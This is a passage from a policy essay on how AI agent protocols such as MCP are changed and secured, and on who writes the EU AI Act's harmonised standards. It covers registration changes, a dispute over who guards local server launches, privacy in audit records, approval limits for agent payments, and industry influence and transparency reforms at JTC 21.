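In the replacement, the application publishes its details at a web address it controls and uses that address as its ID. Model Context Protocol requires the server that issues tokens to check that the ID in the published details matches the address exactly. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change, trust then comes from the application's domain, so the application doesn't need to register beforehand.

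MCP's maintainers made this the preferred method eight months after they introduced the original, which is very fast by the standards of HTTPS. But because of their notice policy, the old method will stay in the specification for at least 28 months in total, and servers that nobody updates could use it for longer. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has a similar policy for old names in A2A messages, under which maintainers SHOULD NOT remove a deprecated name before the next major version.

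Premise 4, that adopted protocols are hard to change, therefore applies more to installed software than to specifications. The comparison with the web may also make agent protocols look more rigid than they are. If the few companies with the most popular AI assistants refused to connect to servers that use the old registration method, most server operators would have a strong reason to upgrade, much as browser warnings pushed websites towards HTTPS. Market concentration can make a protocol easier to change if the leading companies want the change.

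### Who should guard the launch of local servers

In April 2026, a dispute arose over how much security the protocol itself should provide for local servers. An MCP client can start a server on the user's own computer by running a command from its configuration. The security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits passed this command to the operating system without checking it. Someone able to alter the configuration could therefore make the computer run a harmful program. One proposed fix would have allowed clients to start only verified servers.

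Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol assumes that users can trust their client's configuration, so the developer of the host application is responsible for protecting it. MCP's maintainers later clarified this position in the project's security policy.

There are good arguments both for leaving safety checks to host applications and for building them into the official kits. Many programs run commands from their own configuration files, and a host application is better placed to know where a configuration came from and whether to warn the user. But a check in the kits would protect users of every application built on them. Without one, each developer has to notice the risk and handle it well. MCP already relied partly on applications here. Its November 2025 version called for explicit user consent before a client installed or ran a local server, according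 to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026).

The proposed fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published the required information. Compatibility may not have decided the matter, since Anthropic's stated reason was the division of responsibility. But reversing the decision will become more disruptive as the number of servers grows. Anthropic employees hold the power to veto changes to MCP, so outsiders who disagree have to persuade them or protect their own applications.

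### The case for waiting

The registration problem can also support the opposite conclusion. MCP did include a security rule early, but few developers could implement it safely. A revocation function written in 2025 might have relied on sessions, which MCP removed a year later. A similar worry led Stephen Farrell to suggest that agentproto wait for a proof of concept. Cullen Jennings, one of the proponents, accepted that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today. Models also change every few months, so a rule that fits today's attacks may not fit next year's.

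The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that developers can now use optional extensions to add and revise capabilities without enlarging the core of the protocol. An optional extension suits a display feature better than a stop order, because a stop order is useful only if the other side supports it.

MCP's maintainers have found a better compromise for one small security feature. When a user approves access, the reply can identify the server that sent it, which helps the client detect a reply from the wrong server. Servers SHOULD include this information now, and clients MUST check it when it is present. The maintainers have said they expect to require it of servers in a future version, which gives developers notice and time to find problems. A trip-wide identifier or a basic stop order could follow the same path, but rules for what a model may infer from a vague instruction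 are probably not ready for it.

### When oversight becomes surveillance

An audit record that proves who authorised a hotel booking also reveals where the traveller planned to stay. If three companies handle the request under the same identifier, they can match their records, and so could a thief or a government. The IETF refused to build wiretapping into its protocols partly because such access weakens security for everyone. Unlike the target of a wiretap, the traveller may know about the audit records and want them, but other people can still misuse them.

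MCP already has a feature that can be used both to restrict agents and to monitor the people who use them. Since July, clients that connect over the web have had to put the name of the tool they are calling in the request header, where a gateway can read it without examining the rest of the message. Servers can ask clients to copy some of the tool's inputs there too. An employer could use this to block agents from making payments, or to record every medical tool an employee's agent consults. The MCP specification warns that developers SHOULD NOT put passwords or personal information in these headers, but a tool's name can itself reveal private information.

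In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what this means for the people they act for. The reasons differ between companies. Before a traveller arrives, the hotel may need to know only that the booking is authorised and that someone will pay. The booking company could keep the link to the traveller and give the hotel a separate identifier, which an investigator could trace with the booking company's help. At the agentproto session, Nicholas Jones similarly proposed passing on trust in a request without necessarily passing on the requester's identity. Using separate identifiers would make audits slower, and the audits would fail if the booking company lost its records or refused to cooperate.

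AUDIT's proponents have recognised the problem, but their draft charter from May leaves it mainly to guidance. The extensions that carry audit information would be formal standards, while advice on privacy-aware auditing would go in a separate deployment document. Unless the extensions include their own privacy requirements, a company could comply with them fully and still collect far more about the traveller than an audit needs.

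## Who should decide questions of value in standards

How much an audit record should reveal about a traveller is partly an engineering question, because engineers can find out which details an investigator needs. It also depends on how much privacy the traveller should give up so that investigators can work faster, which is a question of value. Standards often contain both kinds of question in the same clause.

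### Technical choices and choices of value

To tell a technical choice from a question of value, it helps to ask whether people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree. Suppose a protocol has to record when the traveller approved a payment, either as an ordinary date or as the number of seconds since 1970. The choice of format is technical. Engineers may argue about which is easier to read or takes less space, but they all want software to read the time correctly, and hardly anyone outside the committee has a stake in the answer.

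Suppose the standard has to set the largest payment an agent can make without a person's approval. Agents make 1,000 purchases, of which 200 cost more than €100, including 20 that cost more than €1,000. At every price, 1% of purchases are mistakes. A limit of €100 produces 200 approval requests and gives people a chance to stop about two mistakes. A limit of €1,000 produces 20 requests, but people could stop only about one mistake in every 5,000 purchases.

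Experts can measure all of this, including how often people approve requests without reading them, but they can't determine from those measurements whether stopping about two more mistakes is worth 180 more interruptions. A traveller who can't afford to lose €500 may answer differently from one who can, and a shop that keeps the money from mistaken purchases has a reason to prefer a high limit.

Defaults are harder to classify. Suppose a new version of the protocol adds a field for the user's approval. Older software does not send this field, so the standard has to specify what the receiver does when it is missing. If the receiver treats a missing field as refusal, older assistants can no longer buy anything. If it treats a missing field as approval, people who were never asked count as having agreed. Engineers could reasonably describe the second option as backward compatibility, but it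 also shifts the risk onto the user.

The W3C faced this problem with Do Not Track, a signal that let a browser ask websites not to track its user. The format was simple, a single digit in each web request, but people disagreed about the default. In 2012, Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertising companies objected that a signal sent by default did not express the user's choice, and some refused to honour it. The W3C closed the working group in 2019 without a finished standard.

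Choosing a default is mainly a question of value when most people will never change it and the parties' interests conflict. Engineers can still choose the format of the field.

### How the EU gives standards legal effect

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves many such questions to standards bodies. Most of its rules concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, but the Act describes these duties in general terms. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risks to be acceptable but does not define an acceptable level.

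Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. A technical committee drafts the standard, with Commission officials as observers.
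3. National standards institutes invite public comments and vote on the draft.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that companies following the standard meet the requirements it covers. The European Parliament and member states can still object.

A company may comply in some other way, but without this presumption it has to show that its method meets the Act's requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standards.

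The Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. CEN, which covers most industries, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, are private organisations whose members are national standards institutes. The Commission left out ETSI, reportedly because EU officials thought American and Chinese companies had too much influence there.

The work has gone slowly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of the missing standards, the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and education now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The first of the requested standards, on quality management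 for AI providers, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The delay shows how much influence standards bodies can have over a law even before they finish a standard.

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which run most agents. It points their providers to a code of practice, but following the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does.

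### What JTC 21 decides

CEN and CENELEC gave the AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they had set up in 2021. It has five working groups, and over 160 people attended its meeting in May 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It does not specify how quickly the system must stop or, in most cases, which decisions need a person's approval. JTC 21 began with one draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, now lists human oversight as a separate draft.

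The earlier combined draft covered AI in every sector, according to ETUC's November 2025 edition. A standard that broad has to work for both a hiring tool and a power grid, so it is more likely to describe how companies should choose their oversight measures than to set one approval limit for all of them. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on processes, which can make it harder to enforce an outcome.

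The EU's legislators did set one approval rule themselves. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. So legislators can decide when a person must approve an action, at least for a specific use they understand well.

JTC 21 also deals with fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. One project covers how to assess an AI system's impact on these rights. Another is the standard on risk management. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had finished drafting it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of public comment. The committee has also worked on a list of risks for companies to check. Companies could easily overlook a harm that is not on the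 list.

The clearest dispute over values was about the definition of risk. Some participants wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI, for the Act's quality management requirements. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that the standard was unsuitable because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

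The choice between the two definitions determines whose losses a company has to consider. Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants. If risk means risk to the company, the applicants' lost jobs matter only as far as they might lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, and the company can weigh those costs against the money the software saves. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts in its own right.

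An expert who served on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO standard and was also the editor for JTC 21's work on the subject. JTC 21 wrote its own text instead, after a dispute that delayed the work by over a year. The working group agreed on the text unanimously in October 2025, and it became the standard published a year later.

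The account of the companies' lobbying comes from one anonymous source, but the Commission confirmed the problem with the definition. The same expert said that nobody on the ISO and IEC committee had challenged the definition before JTC 21 discussed it. The case suggests that experts can overlook a value judgment when nobody present has a reason to raise it, and that a public authority with the power to reject the result can correct them.

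### Corporate Europe Observatory's count

Because JTC 21 does not publish its members' employers, outsiders have had to estimate who writes the standards. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 people who took part:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
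| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, presented the result as evidence that large technology companies set their own rules.

The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others described as members in those people's posts or conference profiles. They could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that more than 200 experts were registered. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57. The share of members working for companies or consultancies could then be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 did, to 68%, if all did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants who advertise for clients on LinkedIn may be easier to find there than civil servants.

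Industry had a majority on the list, but a handful of technology companies did not. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one, together about 10% of the people identified. Most companies had only one representative, and over half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. The technology companies may still have more influence than their numbers suggest, since a member of one national committee said that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote any text.

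The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half, citing a survey that JTC 21 had conducted of its members in March 2025. Its reply did not include the exact shares or the number of people who answered, and the full results are on a platform open only to participants.

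The two counts may not conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry, but some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey. If Corporate Europe Observatory had not counted the 24 consultants in its sample as industry, industry's share would have been 38% instead of 55%. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, which neither count shows.

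### Legitimacy by input, process and result

A committee with an industry majority might still make legitimate decisions. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for people to accept a decision: they had a say in it, or it solves their problems well. Vivien Schmidt added a third, the quality of the process in between, which she calls "throughput". For the AI Act's standards, the three come out differently:

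| Source of legitimacy | What it requires | The AI Act's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The people affected, or those they elect, have a say | An elected parliament helped to pass the Act, but consumer and labour groups have no vote on the standards |
| Process | The procedure is open, fair and accountable | The public can comment on drafts, but cannot see the minutes or the participants' employers |
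| Result | The decision works and serves the people affected | Too early to judge, though delays have already postponed protections |

Good results can make up for limited public input. Few people have ever voted on the shape of a plug, but few object, because plugs work and everyone wants much the same thing from them. Good results are a weaker defence on questions of value, where people disagree about what a good result would be. Schmidt argues that a fair process can't make up for other failings in the same way. It wins little credit by itself, but a secretive or biased process can discredit an otherwise sound decision.

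These aims can conflict. In October 2025, the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's work tried to speed up JTC 21. It allowed a draft with enough support in the public comment stage to skip the usual final vote. It also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. These changes could bring the Act's protections into effect sooner, but they give people who arrive late, or who can attend only some meetings, less chance to influence the text. Some of the committee's experts objected, and its chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

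### Experts, governments or neither

One argument for leaving standards to industry experts is that companies that run AI systems have data on how those systems fail and will have to carry out whatever the standard requires. Hennessy and Mügge write in *European standardization in flux* that a standards body can revise a standard more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who criticises the EU's reliance on standards bodies for fundamental rights, grants that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex.

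But knowing what a rule will do does not give anyone the authority to decide whose interests come first. An engineer may know exactly how many mistaken purchases each approval limit would stop and still have no better claim than the traveller to choose the limit. The engineer's employer may also lose money if the limit is low. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had succeeded in "turning a social issue into a technical one".

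If public bodies wrote the standards, these decisions would be made by people whom voters can remove. The AI Act allows a version of this, since the Commission can issue "common specifications" if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. It has some of the necessary expertise. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

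The main difficulty with public authorship is that government control does not guarantee public accountability. Export rules weakened the GEA-1 cipher for mobile data, and most users had no way of finding out for 23 years. Agent protocols also cross borders, so if the EU wrote a payment limit into a protocol used worldwide, it would be deciding for people who cannot vote in EU elections. The IETF gave a similar reason when it refused to build wiretapping into its standards.

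Even strong oversight of a private body has a drawback. Hennessy and Mügge find that the Commission has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, joining working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that this could damage the integrity and legitimacy of the European system. The Commission says that its seven observers explain the law and do not draft the text. In practice, explaining the law may be hard to separate from influencing the draft, because a committee has good reason to follow advice from the institution that will later approve or reject its work.

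Some critics think standards bodies should not decide questions of value. Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* reports that trade unions oppose ISO's plans for standards on AI at work because they see workplace surveillance and automation as political issues on which workers need a proper voice. Giorgi likewise thinks private organisations should not decide questions of fundamental rights. The environmental group ECOS had raised the general problem earlier, in a section of *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) on the risk of delegating political decisions.

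If a standards body refuses to settle a question of value, however, others can still decide it. After the IETF refused to standardise wiretapping, other bodies and equipment makers went ahead with it. Similarly, if neither the law nor the standard specifies when an agent must ask for approval, each company will decide for itself, and the people affected may never learn what it decided. There may be no outside check, because most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance with the AI Act.

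It would be better for engineers to include an approval limit in the protocol as a setting, without fixing its value, and to measure how different limits perform. Each country's legislators would then choose the legal minimum, and users could choose a stricter limit. For example, a law that requires approval for payments above €100 would be much easier to enforce if every payment request stated the amount and included evidence of approval.

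The protocol still needs a default for countries that have not set a limit. Asking the user is probably the safer default, because users who get too many questions will notice and complain, while users the agent never asks may not know they had a choice. But too many questions would lead people to approve everything automatically, so even this default would need testing.

### What participation reforms have achieved

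The EU has tried for years to give groups outside industry more influence over standards. Since 2012, its rules have guaranteed a place in the process for organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. It also funds them. The Commission reports these average yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards, not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
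|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Seems mainly to follow the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The money has increased participation, according to the Commission's own evaluation of the system. It has also brought some important posts. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for several of the most important drafts, including the one that replaced ISO/IEC 42001. But small companies are also part of industry, so this post does not necessarily help consumers or workers. ETUC's post gives it influence over who takes part, but no direct influence over what the standards contain.

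None of the four organisations can vote on a standard. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the text by joining discussions in the working groups, where members decide by consensus. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and said the votes would show whether participation had any effect. Records of whose comments changed the drafts would also show this, but they are confidential.

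The case of ECOS shows that a guaranteed seat is not enough if an organisation has other priorities or too few staff. Giorgi said that collecting members' views while taking part in meetings was a full-time job, and a participant from another non-profit group waited nine months for access to the documents. A seat at JTC 21 also does not guarantee a place at ISO and IEC, where the first version of a European standard may be written. Most of the 11 documents on AI that CEN and CENELEC had published by May 2025 came from ISO and IEC. Free membership of the Agentic AI Foundation does not include a vote.

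The 2022 reform amended the EU's rules so that only delegates from national standards institutes can decide whether a European standards body accepts a Commission request and adopts the resulting standard. This affected ETSI, where companies vote directly, much more than CEN and CENELEC, where national institutes already had the votes.

National delegates are not necessarily independent of industry, because companies also sit on the national committees where each institute forms its position. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the members of some of these committees, and Euronews (2025) gives the corporate share as 56% in France, 58% in the Netherlands and 50% in the UK, whose institute still belongs to CEN and CENELEC. Only two of the UK committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders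 have to present the position their national committee agreed on.

A company with offices in several countries can join several of these national committees, while a consumer group usually cannot, so the committees are a good place to fund participation. ANEC has used a private foundation's grant to train nine consumer specialists from eight countries to take part in them. Some institutes are also hard to join. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reports that a government minister was asked to have Belgium's institute lift its "barrier to entry".

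Reformers have made the least progress on disclosure. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries seemed to have reached a consensus because they made very similar points, but they all turned out to have the same line manager. Publishing employers' names would make such cases easy to spot. But JTC 21's membership list gives only the national institute that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Even the Commission says it does not have this information. 3GPP and the IETF, by contrast, publish enough for researchers to count participants by company.

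Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, publish minutes and employers' names, and make consultants reveal their clients. The Commission replied that expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it does not apply to disclosure, since a company's engineer can take part just as well when their employer is disclosed.

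The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions, which she cannot force the Commission to act on. Her office publicised them two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

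Free access to finished standards has progressed further because of a court ruling. Standards institutes earn part of their income by selling standards, so people have often had to pay to read documents that help define their legal rights. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose them on request. Euronews (2024) reported that CEN and CENELEC responded that they still held the copyright. Access was slow in practice. One group of applicants requested several standards that May, had to apply again in November, and received a decision from the European Commission (2025) only the following year.

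The ruling also applies too late for anyone who wants to influence the text, because the committee has already made its choices by the time a standard has legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

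In October 2026, the Commission proposed new rules that would put finished standards in free online repositories, strengthen the duty to include civil society and academics, and require more transparency. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the rules are also meant to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal. MCP already offers much of the access that the proposal promises, but its users have no vote on when an agent must ask their permission.
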